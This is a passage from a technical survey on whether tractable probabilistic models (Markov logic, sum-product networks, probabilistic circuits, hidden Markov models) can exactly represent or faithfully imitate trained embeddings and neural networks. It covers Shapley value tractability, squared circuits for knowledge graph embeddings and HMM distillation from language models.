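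They showed that the difficulty depends on how regular the evidence is. If everyone in sales emails everyone in legal and there are no other emails, two properties of individuals, "in sales" and "in legal", describe the whole email network. More complicated networks need several such pairs of properties, and the smallest number that works is the network's Boolean rank. Inference is polynomial if this rank stays below a fixed limit. Most real networks have nearly full rank, so Van den Broeck and Darwiche suggest approximating them by networks of low rank. In one small example, this changes a fact in the evidence from true to false. A fidelity test that did this would be asking the proxy about slightly different facts from those given to the original model. (The approximation is itself a matrix factorization, although its entries are only true or false.)

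Kůla and colleagues instead require the graph of known links to have low treewidth. Their algorithm suits evidence that forms structures such as chains or family trees, but not a dense social network.

### Tractable Markov logic and relational SPNs

Another approach restricts the language so that inference is always tractable. Domingos and Webb designed tractable Markov logic, a subset of Markov logic in which every object belongs to a hierarchy of classes and divides into parts. In one of their examples, American society consists of 100 million families. Each family is either traditional, with two parents, or one-parent, and has parts such as adults and children.

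The partition function follows this structure, summing over an object's possible classes and multiplying the results for its parts. Computing it takes time polynomial in the size of the knowledge base. Any SPN can be rewritten as a knowledge base of proportional size, so the language is at least as expressive as SPNs.

The tradeoff is that relations can hold only between parts of the same object, and can depend on each other only through that object's class. Marriages within a family fit this pattern, but the rule "friends of friends are friends" doesn't when it is applied across a whole country. Domingos and Webb say that networks are manageable if they form nested clusters, such as schools within cities, with a limited number of links between clusters.

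Relational SPNs, the circuit templates of Nath and Domingos, remove one limitation of tractable Markov logic, whose knowledge bases fix in advance which objects exist. A relational SPN can be trained on one set of objects and applied to another of a different size. A template for a nation might have one government and any number of people. It represents "supports the government" through a summary, such as the fraction of people who do, so it treats the people as interchangeable.

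Nath and Domingos compared relational SPNs with MSL and LSM, two programs for learning MLNs, on data about a university computer science department. They trained on four research areas and predicted people's positions and who wrote each paper in the fifth, with 80% of those facts given. They also trained on artificial social networks of 100 people and predicted missing friendships in such networks. Accuracy is again the area under the precision-recall curve.

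| Task and measure | Relational SPN | MSL | LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department: accuracy | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Department: training time | 9 s | 14,094 s | 1,620 s |
| Friendships, 400 people: accuracy | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Friendships, 400 people: inference time | 1.3 s | 1,753 s | 331 s |

The speed advantage is very large, but the accuracy results don't show that the representation itself is better. The MLNs answered by sampling, and their learning programs had to find good formulas without help. The larger networks also exposed the MLNs to the domain-size problem. With weights that MSL learned from 100 people, they tended to predict that everyone was friends with everyone. On a third task, finding bugs in short Python programs, relational SPNs ranked 64% of lines as less suspicious than the faulty one, hardly more than MSL's 62%.

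For relational SPNs, someone must also specify how objects divide into parts. Nath and Domingos used a community-detection program to do this for the social networks. The circuits represent relations through summaries, so they aren't suited to patterns that follow a particular path, such as from a person to a birthplace to a country. The birthplace rule is therefore a poor fit for both compromises.

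### Missing inputs and Shapley values

Explanations often require a different kind of query: what would the model predict, on average, if we knew only some of the inputs? The answer depends on the model *f* and on the distribution of the inputs. If *x*ₛ stands for the known values, the expected prediction is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\big]$$

An SPN can compute this average exactly for a decision tree. Each leaf corresponds to a set of conditions on the inputs, so we compute the probability of meeting those conditions given the known values, multiply it by the leaf's prediction, and add up the results. This takes two passes through the SPN for each leaf.

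Shapley values use these averages to divide a prediction among the inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected prediction when we reveal that input, over every order of revealing the inputs. Suppose a model predicts that someone has tenure if they are both a professor and an employee at a university, and the inputs follow the professor table. The expected prediction is 0.18 before we reveal either input. It rises to 0.90 if we reveal only that the person is a professor, 0.47 if we reveal only that they are an employee, and 1 if we reveal both. Revealing "professor" adds 0.72 if it comes first and 0.53 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is about 0.62. The value for "employee" is about 0.20.

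This is the conditional version. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, also study two others. The interventional version draws missing inputs from their distribution but ignores their connection with the known ones. The baseline version replaces missing inputs with fixed reference values. In the same example, with "no" as the reference value for both inputs, they give different explanations:

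| Version | Professor | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Interventional | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Computing conditional Shapley values for *n* inputs involves 2ⁿ sets of known values, so an efficient method has to exploit the structure of both the model and the distribution. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) proves that the computation takes polynomial time for decision trees if the inputs form a Markov chain, where each input depends directly only on the one before it. Previous polynomial-time results assumed that all inputs were independent.

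Slightly richer distributions make the conditional version hard again. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof that it is #P-hard for decision trees under naive Bayes, in which the inputs are independent within each class. A naive Bayes distribution is an SPN with a single sum node, so the problem is also #P-hard for SPNs in general. Each average is easy to compute with an SPN, but the number of averages to combine is still exponential. Marzouk and colleagues proved the same hardness for hidden Markov models, another kind of probabilistic circuit. Under hidden Markov models, though, the interventional and baseline versions take polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression, and ensembles of trees that predict a number. For several kinds of neural network, even the baseline version is hard.

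Exact Shapley values are therefore one practical reason to replace a neural network with a decision tree. But these values explain the tree's predictions, and they apply to the network only as far as the tree is faithful to it.

Forward chaining through a rule set is fast, but computing exact Shapley values for the rule set can be hard. A set of rules that predicts "yes" whenever at least one rule applies is a formula in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of "ands"). *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that computing Shapley values for such formulas is #P-hard in general, but takes linear time for weighted formulas, where each rule that applies adds its weight to a total. Overlap between the rules causes the difficulty. If at most one rule can apply at a time, Marzouk and de la Higuera's polynomial-time result for Markov chains also covers the rule set.

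### Tractable does not mean readable

A representation can be tractable without being readable. In *Learning and Inference in Tractable Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, Niepert and Domingos built a tractable Markov logic knowledge base with millions of objects and billions of parameters. It answers queries in under a second, but nobody could read it through. Another example is the original matrix factorization, which computes each score with a single dot product.

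Researchers have also used weighted automata, which process a sequence by multiplying matrices, as proxies for neural networks. Marzouk and de la Higuera observe that this work assumes, without a formal argument, that the automata are more transparent than the networks. Their algorithm computes exact explanations of an automaton's output in polynomial time, but a person looking at the automaton's matrices sees only tables of numbers. By contrast, the rule "friends of friends are friends" is easy to understand, but its three variables put it outside the general guarantee for lifted inference.

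## Can a trained model be rewritten exactly in one of these forms?

Some trained models can be translated exactly. Several popular knowledge graph embeddings compute their scores with the same sums and products as a sum-product network (SPN), and certain neural networks have exact counterparts in Markov logic or among Bayesian networks. Such a translation is decompositional because it reuses the model's own parameters. It can make new kinds of questions answerable, but it keeps the original model's hidden quantities and leaves them unnamed.

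### Embedding scores are already circuits

CP, one of the simplest knowledge graph embeddings, has a vector for each part of a triple (a subject, a relation and an object). It multiplies the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products:

$$\phi(s,r,o) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_{si}\,w_{ri}\,b_{oi}$$

This is a sum node over *d* product nodes. *How to Turn Your Knowledge Graph Embeddings into Generative Models* (Loconte, Peharz and colleagues, 2023) proves that the scores of the embeddings CP, RESCAL, TuckER and ComplEx are complete and decomposable circuits. Each leaf is a look-up table that returns one coordinate of one vector. RESCAL and TuckER multiply more combinations of coordinates than CP does, and ComplEx uses complex numbers, which introduce a subtraction. All four circuits have three variables (the subject, the relation and the object), whereas a Markov logic network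 (MLN) has a yes-or-no variable for every possible fact.

The circuit form makes it cheap to add up the scores of all triples. Suppose a graph has two people, Ferguson (2, 1) and Gray (1, 3), two relations, "professor at" (3, 1) and "student at" (1, 3), and two universities, Harvard (3, 1) and Yale (1, 2). The score for Ferguson being a professor at Harvard is 2 × 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 19. To find the total for all eight triples, we can add the vectors of each kind first, which gives (3, 4), (4, 4) and (4, 3), and then score the results: 3 × 4 × 4 + 4 × 4 × 3 = 96. In general,

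$$\sum_{s,r,o}\phi(s,r,o) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_s a_{si}\Big)\Big(\sum_r w_{ri}\Big)\Big(\sum_o b_{oi}\Big)$$

FB15k-237, with 14,541 entities and 237 relations, has about 50 billion possible triples. The shortcut adds up 29,319 vectors instead of scoring them all.

If the scores were unnormalised probabilities, the triple about Ferguson would have probability 19/96, or about 0.20. But an embedding's scores can be negative, and the usual way to turn them into probabilities makes a triple's probability proportional to *e* to the power of its score. The shortcut adds scores, not their exponentials, so it doesn't give the original model's partition function. To use the shortcut, we have to change how scores become probabilities.

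### Non-negative parameters or squaring

Loconte and colleagues offer two ways to do this. One is to train the embedding with no negative numbers. The circuit is then an ordinary SPN, and each coordinate of CP is an unnamed group of triples, as in the second professor circuit. In the small example, the first coordinate accounts for 48 of the total of 96, so half of the probability belongs to the first group. Within that group, the subject is Ferguson with probability 2/3, the relation is "professor at" with probability 3/4 and the university is Harvard with probability 3/4, all independently. Someone could list each group's most probable members and try to give it a name. (ComplEx needs a further constraint because of its subtraction, and in general it doesn't keep this mixture reading.)

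A trained embedding normally contains negative numbers, however, so this method requires training a new model. The other method, squaring the score, can keep the trained parameters as they are. A square is never negative, and the total is still fairly cheap to compute:

$$\sum_{s,r,o}\phi(s,r,o)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_s a_{si}a_{sj}\Big)\Big(\sum_r w_{ri}w_{rj}\Big)\Big(\sum_o b_{oi}b_{oj}\Big)$$

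With 1,000 coordinates, this takes on the order of 30 billion multiplications for FB15k-237, compared with 50 trillion for scoring every triple.

Once the scores are squared, the model can no longer be read as a mixture. If one coordinate contributes 3 to a triple's score and another contributes −2, the squared score is 1, which is less than the 9 or 4 that either would produce alone. *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) interprets both kinds of circuit as summing out hidden variables. A non-negative circuit adds up the groups' probabilities, while a squared circuit adds up signed or complex contributions and squares the total, so a triple no longer divides into shares from different groups.

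### When squaring preserves the ranking

A squared circuit ranks the answers to every query in the same order as the original embedding if the embedding's scores are never negative. For example, Loconte and colleagues report that ComplEx gave scores of 2.3 and 1.3 to two candidates for what the drug loxoprofen interacts with. Their squares, 5.29 and 1.69, are in the same order. But a third candidate with a score of −3 would move from last place to first, because its square is 9.

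On three benchmark graphs, the vast majority of the scores examined were non-negative. Squaring should therefore change few rankings, but even a few negative scores are enough to break the guarantee.

A squared circuit can rank an embedding's answers in exactly the same order as the embedding does and still give them different probabilities. If we consider only the first two candidates, the exponential method gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.73, and squaring gives it 0.76. If both scores were 10 points higher, the exponential method would still give 0.73, but squaring would give 0.54.

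The published comparison of the two methods measures accuracy. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. Each is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct answer, so a perfect model scores 1.

| Embedding | Form | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | ogbl-biokg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP | Original | 0.310 | 0.105 | 0.831 |
| CP | Non-negative | 0.237 | 0.027 | 0.496 |
| CP | Squared | 0.315 | 0.104 | 0.848 |
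| ComplEx | Original | 0.342 | 0.471 | 0.829 |
| ComplEx | Non-negative | 0.214 | 0.030 | 0.503 |
| ComplEx | Squared | 0.334 | 0.420 | 0.858 |

The non-negative models did much worse, while the squared ones mostly came close to the originals or beat them. All these models started from fresh parameters, so the table doesn't measure how faithfully they reproduce the originals. An improvement from 0.829 to 0.858 would be a flaw in a proxy, because it means the squared model gives different answers from the original.

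In a second experiment, which is closer to a fidelity test, Loconte and colleagues copied the parameters of a trained ComplEx into a squared circuit. With no further training, the circuit scored 0.462 on WN18RR, compared with 0.470 for the original in that experiment, and 0.828 on ogbl-biokg, compared with 0.829. Near-equal accuracy suggests that the rankings are similar but doesn't prove it, because two models can make different mistakes equally often.

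Of the two kinds of circuit, only the squared one can copy the trained model, but it lacks the groups that someone might interpret in a non-negative circuit. Both are also very large. The ComplEx circuit for ogbl-biokg, a biomedical graph with 93,773 entities, has about 375 million edges at embedding size 1,000, or roughly 4,000 per entity.

### What a distribution over triples can answer

The squared circuit can efficiently perform tasks that the original embedding can't. For example, it can generate new triples by sampling a subject, then a relation given the subject, then an object given both.

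The squared circuit can also take account of logical constraints. In ogbl-biokg, "interacts" should link drugs to proteins, but in the loxoprofen example ComplEx gave the higher score to phosphoric acid, which is not a protein. Across the test queries, at embedding size 1,000, ComplEx ranked more than 200 such impossible triples first. Multiplying the squared circuit by a second circuit, which is 1 for permitted triples and 0 for all others, removes these errors. A proxy for debugging should keep them, but the second circuit can still be used to calculate the exact share of the squared model's probability that falls on permitted triples, by dividing their total by the total for all triples.

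The circuit can't represent how facts combine, though, because it only describes one triple drawn at random. Loconte and colleagues interpret a triple's probability as proportional to its chance of being true. In the professor example, a random true fact is "professor at" with probability 0.20/(0.20 + 0.38), or about 0.34, and "employee at" with probability 0.66. These numbers would be the same even if no professor were an employee. The 2015 rules and tree were meant to describe this kind of connection between relations.

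### Tensor factorizations in general

CP is one of the tensor factorizations, which approximate a table with any number of dimensions by combining smaller tables. *What is the Relationship between Tensor Factorizations and Circuits* (Loconte, Mari and colleagues, 2024) uses circuits to generalise popular factorizations, including deeper ones that factorize in several stages. *From Tensor Networks to Tractable Circuits, and Back* (Quist, Farreras and colleagues, 2026) matches some practical classes of tensor network to classes of circuit that researchers had studied separately for automated reasoning. These correspondences widen the range of models that a circuit can represent exactly.

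Other recent research reduces the computation needed for squaring. The sum for squared CP has *d*² terms, one for each ordered pair of coordinates *i* and *j*. If the subject coordinates are orthogonal, meaning that the sum of *a*ₛᵢ*a*ₛⱼ over all subjects is zero whenever *i* and *j* differ, only *d* terms remain. Some tensor networks already had "canonical forms" based on this idea, and *How to Square Tensor Networks and Circuits Without Squaring Them* (Loconte, Javaloy and Vergari, 2025) extends it to circuits with other structures. An embedding trained without such a condition won't usually satisfy it, so the method is mainly useful for new models.

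### Why the 2015 factorization doesn't fit

The 2015 matrix factorization also adds up products of coordinates, so its score θ is a circuit over two variables, the relation and the pair of entities. But the model then applies a sigmoid, which squeezes θ into a probability, and the sigmoid of a sum isn't the sum of the sigmoids. In the earlier example, θ was 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the sigmoid gave 0.92. Applying the sigmoid to 3 and −0.5 separately gives 0.95 and 0.38, which add up to 1.33. The shortcut for adding up scores therefore doesn't work for adding up these probabilities.

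Squaring θ instead doesn't work either, because it would rank a firmly rejected fact with θ = −4 above an accepted one with θ = 2.5. Almost every fact fell below the 2015 threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to θ = 0, so almost every θ was negative. Adding a constant large enough to make every score positive would preserve the ranking, but the resulting probabilities would depend on the constant.

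A different circuit can represent the factorization exactly if we treat its scores as probabilities and the facts about each pair as independent given those scores. Each pair has a product node with 4,111 leaves, one for each relation, and each leaf stores the factorization's probability for that relation. A single sum node joins all the products with equal weights. This SPN correctly describes how the relations combine over all pairs, and can compute exactly what share of professor pairs are also employee pairs. But it stores every entry of the completed table, so for 10,000 pairs it would have 41 million leaves. Making it smaller would require merging similar pairs, and it would then only approximate the factorization.

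### Sigmoid networks as infinite trees

Neural networks with sigmoid units have a closer connection to Bayesian networks and MLNs. For example, suppose a unit predicts "employee at" from "professor at", with a bias of −1.10 and a weight of 3.30. For professors, the unit outputs the sigmoid of 2.20, which is 0.9. For everyone else, it outputs the sigmoid of −1.10, which is 0.25. These are the conditional probabilities in the professor example, and the MLN for that example also has a weight of −1.10 on "employee at" and 3.30 on the professor rule.

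Treating every hidden unit in a larger network as a yes-or-no variable in the same way changes the predictions. Suppose a hidden unit has the value 0.5 and feeds an output unit with a weight of 4. The network multiplies 0.5 by 4 and outputs the sigmoid of 2, which is 0.88. In a Bayesian network, the hidden variable is true half the time and false half the time. The output probability is 0.98 when it is true and 0.5 when it is false, so the average is 0.74. The two results differ because the neural network passes on the hidden unit's average value as though it were the actual value.

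Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, construct a probabilistic model that does match the neural network. The construction has two steps:

1. If a unit feeds several others, give each of them its own copy of the unit, along with copies of everything that leads into it. This turns the network into one or more trees.
2. Replace every unit except the outputs with *L* copies, again including everything that leads into them, and divide the weights by *L*.

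With many copies of the hidden unit in the example, close to half are true at any time. Each true copy contributes 4/*L*, so the total input to the output unit is close to 2, as in the neural network. The output probabilities for different numbers of copies are as follows.

| Copies of the hidden unit | Bayesian network | Markov network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.741 | 0.965 |
| 10 | 0.865 | 0.900 |
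| 100 | 0.879 | 0.883 |
| Limit | 0.881 | 0.881 |

The Markov network starts too high because its links have no direction, so the output also affects the hidden unit. Li and colleagues use the Markov version to prove that as *L* grows without limit, each unit's probability given the inputs approaches its value in the neural network's forward pass, the calculation from inputs to outputs. The gradients used in training also match, so ordinary training of the neural network is equivalent to fitting the infinite model.

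This model is too large to write out, because with three hidden layers and *L* = 100, each unit in the first layer would need at least a million copies. The exact result also holds only for sigmoid units. For ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, Li and colleagues sketch an extension that treats each one as infinitely many sigmoid units. Other kinds of unit need extra normalisation, which they discuss only as an approximation.

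### A finite description in Markov logic

A finite set of MLN formulas can describe an infinite Markov network because each formula applies to any number of objects. *Neural Markov Prolog* (Thomson and Page, 2023) uses formulas that join two statements with "and", such as "the hidden unit is true and the output is true". Each of these formulas has the weight of one connection, and formulas with a single statement supply the biases.

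To describe the copies, they add arguments to the statements. One argument records which unit a copy feeds, which handles the first step. Another lists copy numbers, one for each layer between the copy and the output, which handles the second. The copy numbers act as the MLN's objects, so the formulas stay the same however many copies there are, but the formulas' weights still have to shrink as *L* grows.

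This division by *L* resembles the domain-size corrections for MLNs. The output hardly affects any one copy of a hidden unit, just as rain hardly affected any one person in the corrected umbrella example. In the infinite model, the output has no effect on any one copy, and information flows only forwards, as in the neural network.

The infinite model makes the translation exact, but it limits how well probabilistic algorithms can reason backwards from a network's outputs, as Li and colleagues hope to do. Once the inputs are known, learning the output doesn't change the probability of any copy of a hidden unit. Their practical algorithm uses a finite *L*, so it works with an approximation. They tested it by adjusting trained networks to give better probabilities, with mixed results. With *L* = 10, the average error fell from 0.034 to 0.024 on one artificial dataset but rose from 0.028 to 0.033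 on another whose variables had stronger links. These adjustments change the network's weights, so the result describes a new network.

The Markov logic version describes a network's wiring well. Thomson and Page use one short rule to define a three-by-three image filter, and the rule stands for nine weighted formulas applied across the whole image. A fully connected network with a million connections needs a million formulas, because each connection has its own weight. Most of these formulas would relate one numbered hidden unit to another. Thrun's objection to early rule extraction applies here too, because these units needn't stand for anything a person could name.

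### Graph neural networks as relational Bayesian networks

For graph neural networks, a finite translation is possible. Pojer, Passerini and Jaeger (2023), in *Generalized Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks by Relational Bayesian Network Encodings*, use relational Bayesian networks, in which a formula with variables defines the probability of each property or relation given its parents. In a simple graph neural network with sigmoid units, coordinate *i* of a node's next vector is

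$$h_i^{k+1}(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{y \in N(x)} \sum_j U_{ij}\,h_j^k(y)\Big)$$

where *N*(*x*) is the set of *x*'s neighbours, the *U*ᵢⱼ are learned weights and σ is the sigmoid. A relational Bayesian network can express this directly as "combine these weighted values over all *y* linked to *x*, using logistic regression". Each coordinate in each layer becomes one formula, and the last formula gives the probability of the node's label. No infinite copying is necessary because the hidden coordinates remain steps in a calculation. Only the label, the node's observed properties and the links are random variables.

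The graph neural network defines the probability of a label given a graph, but not the probability of the graph itself. Pojer and colleagues therefore combine the network with separate probabilities for properties and links to form a complete joint distribution. This lets a user ask which properties or links would explain a known label.

They tried this on small random graphs in which a node belonged to a class if there were two or three blue nodes it had no link to. The trained network classified 99.4% of test cases correctly. In one graph, they supplied the links and classes but left most of the colours unknown. The definition of the class implied that one node had to be blue and two others couldn't be, and the model gave these nodes probabilities of being blue of 0.83, 0.13 and 0.12. They attribute the remaining uncertainty to the network having learned the definition imperfectly.

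The added link probabilities can also determine the answer. When Pojer and colleagues asked for the most probable links given the colours and classes, the resulting graphs agreed with the definition if the assumed link probability was moderate. At 0.1 and 0.95, that assumption outweighed the network, and the graphs contradicted the definition.

On Mutagenicity, the set of molecules from the earlier tests of rule extraction, this flexibility let them run an experiment that a fixed set of extracted rules would not have allowed. They searched for the graphs that best represented each class. These consisted almost entirely of uncommon elements, which suggested that the network might rely on rare atoms. They then made carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen much more probable and searched again. The new graphs contained only these four elements, yet the best example of the mutagenic class still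 had a probability of 0.95, so the network's predictions didn't depend on rare elements alone.

The translation is exact, but the software only approximates the answers to these new questions. It estimates conditional probabilities by sampling and finds a candidate for the most probable graph by a partly greedy search with random restarts. So far it handles only small networks.

### Exact models with unnamed parts

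An exact translation is also not always unique. Each rotation of the 2015 factorization's vectors gives a different circuit for θ with the same scores, so matching the scores is no reason to read meaning into the parts of one circuit rather than another.

Probabilistic notation can make hidden quantities look more meaningful than they are. A tensor train multiplies a chain of small tables along a sequence and has the same layout as a hidden Markov model. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) warns that when the tables contain arbitrary real numbers, the dimensions linking them have no probabilistic interpretation, and there is no hidden process behind the sequence.

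A circuit can have named parts if it is built from them. *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets* (2025) builds a circuit over logical rules whose relations all come from the knowledge graph, so a reader can look up what each rule means. But that circuit is a separate model of the graph, and its answers need not match those of any embedding.

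## How faithfully can they learn to imitate a model?

The 2015 factorization has no compact exact translation, so a proxy for it has to be trained on its outputs. Researchers have trained large probabilistic circuits with help from neural networks, and have fitted hidden Markov models (HMMs) directly to the output of language models. But they mostly wanted better models of data or more control over generated text, so they measured fidelity only incidentally. No published study appears to have fitted a Markov logic network (MLN) or a sum-product network (SPN) to an already trained factorization or neural network as a readable proxy and measured how closely the two agree.

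### Borrowing a neural network's features

A bigger circuit can represent more distributions, but for years bigger circuits performed hardly any better. Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck (2022) attributed this to training in *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation*. Most sum nodes act as hidden variables, so a large circuit has many layers of unobserved variables, and the usual training method ends up with poor guesses of their values. Latent variable distillation takes the initial guesses from a neural network.

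The second professor circuit shows why this helps. It divides pairs into two unnamed groups, and training it normally means alternating between guessing each pair's group and adjusting the probabilities. If someone supplied the groups, we could calculate the probabilities by counting. Suppose 50 of 200 pairs are labeled "group 1", and of those 50, 40 are professor pairs and 45 are employee pairs. The group's weight is then 50/200 = 0.25, and its leaf probabilities are 40/50 = 0.8 and 45/50 = 0.9.

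Liu and colleagues trained HMMs on passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. To choose the hidden state at position 30, they ran each passage through the transformer BERT, took its feature vectors for tokens 30 to 32, and clustered the passages by these vectors, with each cluster becoming one hidden state. They did the same for every position, used the labelled passages to set the HMM's initial probabilities, and then continued training on the text without the labels. As the number of hidden states grew from 128 to 1,250, HMMs that started from BERT's clusters kept improving, while those with random starting values soon stopped.

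For images, they clustered features from a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of pictures. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) then refined the method in *Understanding the Distillation Process from Deep Generative Models to Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*. The table gives bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value of a pixel, so lower is better. Glow is a neural generative model.

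| Images | Best earlier circuit | 2022 method | 2023 method | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet32 | 4.82 | 4.38 | 4.06 | 4.09 |
| ImageNet64 | 4.67 | 4.12 | 3.80 | 3.81 |
| CIFAR | 4.61 | 4.37 | 3.87 | 3.35 |

These are large improvements, but they measure how well the circuits model photographs. The circuit is trained on labels based on the neural network's features, not on the network's predictions, and the last stage of training uses the original data. So the method trains better circuits, but it doesn't by itself produce a proxy for BERT or the autoencoder.

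### When the student scores higher than its teacher

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a network called the teacher. The 2023 paper reports that a student circuit can score higher than its teacher, which does not necessarily mean that it failed to imitate the teacher.

The teacher in that experiment was a VQ-VAE, which generates an image from a grid of hidden codes. The exact probability of an image is a sum over all possible grids. There are too many grids to add up, so researchers score such models by a lower bound on the log-probability. The teacher's bound was −2,493, and the circuit's corresponding bound was −2,499. The circuit can also compute the sum exactly, which gave a log-probability of −2,317.

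The second professor circuit shows how one model can have two scores. It gives an "employee only" pair a probability of 0.20, with 0.045 from the first group and 0.155 from the second. The logarithm of the full probability is −1.61, but counting only the second group gives −1.86. Similarly, most of the student's apparent advantage comes from scoring it exactly. Liu and colleagues conclude from the two similar bounds that this student almost perfectly simulates its teacher, but similar averages don't prove that the two models assign similar probabilities to each image.

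Other parts of the 2023 method do lead the student away from the teacher. The method moves image patches to whichever cluster the circuit models best, even if the teacher's features would place them in another. Further training on real images rewards the student for correcting the teacher's mistakes. Liu and colleagues also altered the teacher so that it generates each patch from that patch's code alone. This made the teacher worse but easier to copy, and the circuit's score on ImageNet32 improved from 4.18 to 4.06. These choices suit someone who wants a good model of images rather than a faithful proxy for an existing model.

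### Hidden Markov models that imitate language models

HMMs distilled from language models are closer to proxies because their training data come from the original model. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, trained an HMM with 4,096 hidden states on passages generated by the language model GPT-2 large. They drew 200,000 new passages for each of 40 rounds of training. Giving these passages as high a probability as possible minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the language model *P* and the HMM *Q*:

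$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero only if *P* and *Q* are identical, so this is pedagogical extraction that aims directly at fidelity.

The purpose of their system, GeLaTo, was to make GPT-2 write sentences containing given keywords. A language model picks one token at a time. To find out how likely a keyword is to appear later, it would have to consider every possible continuation. An HMM can compute this probability exactly for its own distribution, so GeLaTo combines the two models:

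$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, \text{keywords}) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) \times P_{\text{HMM}}(\text{keywords} \mid \text{text}, \text{next})$$

Say GPT-2 gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.4, and the HMM estimates that the keywords will appear with probability 0.1 after "dog" and 0.3 after "cat". The products are 0.06 and 0.12, so the combined system picks "cat" two times out of three.

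Later systems use the same idea for other kinds of control. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which handles any constraint that a finite automaton can check, such as a word limit. Its largest HMM had 32,768 hidden states and about two billion parameters, and was trained on five million samples from the language model TULU2-7B. In a story-continuation task, 92% of Ctrl-G's continuations met the constraints and scored above 3 out of 5 for quality, compared with 56% of GPT-4's.

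Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, replaced the strict constraint with a simple classifier, such as one that estimates whether a text is toxic. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, extended the approach to nested formats such as JSON and SQL. Their algorithm takes polynomial time, whereas the computation Ctrl-G's method needs for these formats grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses an HMM during reinforcement learning to make a model try phrases such as "working backwards" when it solves mathematics problems.

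### How closely do they match?

These systems can work well with an HMM that is not very faithful. GeLaTo's sentences contained the required keywords 100% of the time, but this only requires the HMM to assign zero probability to any choice that makes the keywords impossible. Most of the fluency comes from the language model. The reinforcement learning method distils its HMM once, from the model's initial state, and keeps using it as the model changes. It can correct for the HMM's influence because the exact probability of every guided choice is known, however inaccurate the HMM is.

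A closer match between the HMM and the language model improves the combined system's text. GeLaTo's sentences got better as its HMM gave higher probabilities to GPT-2's samples, but the evidence from TRACE is weaker. With an HMM trained on one million samples from the language model Gemma-2B, average worst-case toxicity was 0.195, compared with 0.359 for Gemma alone. Training on ten million samples lowered it only to 0.189, and the text became slightly less fluent by an automatic measure. This is a small change for ten times as much data, though Weng and colleagues call the effect of HMM quality significant.

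*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of poor fidelity. They distilled an HMM from GPT-2 large and gave it the phrase "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed the HMM's predictions for the next word, although "season" and "game" should become much less likely.

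One reason is that earlier text can affect an HMM's predictions only through the current hidden state. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the information passed on, in bits, is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. The limit is 12 bits for 4,096 states and 15 bits for 32,768. Raising it by one bit requires twice as many states and four times as many transition probabilities.

One hybrid uses GPT-2's own features to predict the hidden state and an HMM to predict everything after that. Its perplexity was 10–15% lower than a standard HMM's when averaged over whole continuations, and 60% lower for the next token alone. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so on samples from GPT-2, a 60% reduction means that the divergence from GPT-2 fell by −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The hybrid's divergence can't be negative, so the standard HMM's must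 have been at least 0.92. This means that the standard HMM gave the token GPT-2 chose, on (geometric) average, at most 40% of the probability that GPT-2 gave it.

This large gain in fidelity improved control only modestly. On the toxicity measure, GPT-2 alone scored 0.385, the system with the standard HMM scored 0.163, and the system with the hybrid scored 0.152. How well a model steers a language model is therefore a poor measure of its fidelity. The hybrid is also a less useful proxy than its perplexity suggests, because it relies on the transformer that a proxy is meant to explain.

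### Markov logic networks trained with neural networks

When researchers combine MLNs with neural networks, they usually use the neural network to approximate the MLN. *Probabilistic Logic Neural Networks for Reasoning* (Qu and Tang, 2019) introduced pLogicNet, in which an MLN defines a joint distribution over the facts in a knowledge graph. Exact inference would be too slow, so a knowledge graph embedding estimates the missing facts. Training alternates between fitting the embedding to the known facts and those that are probable under the MLN, and adjusting the MLN's weights to fit the known facts together with the embedding's predictions. ExpressGNN, from *Efficient Probabilistic Logic Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), uses a graph neural network to approximate the MLN.

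Half of pLogicNet's training cycle fits an MLN's weights to an embedding's scores, which is almost what a proxy needs. But the embedding has already learned partly from the MLN, so agreement between them at the end doesn't show that an MLN could describe an embedding trained without one. Both papers also evaluate how accurately their systems fill in missing facts, not fidelity. A simple way to adapt pLogicNet would be to train the embedding alone, freeze it, and then run only the step that adjusts the MLN's weights.

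### Extending the 2015 experiment

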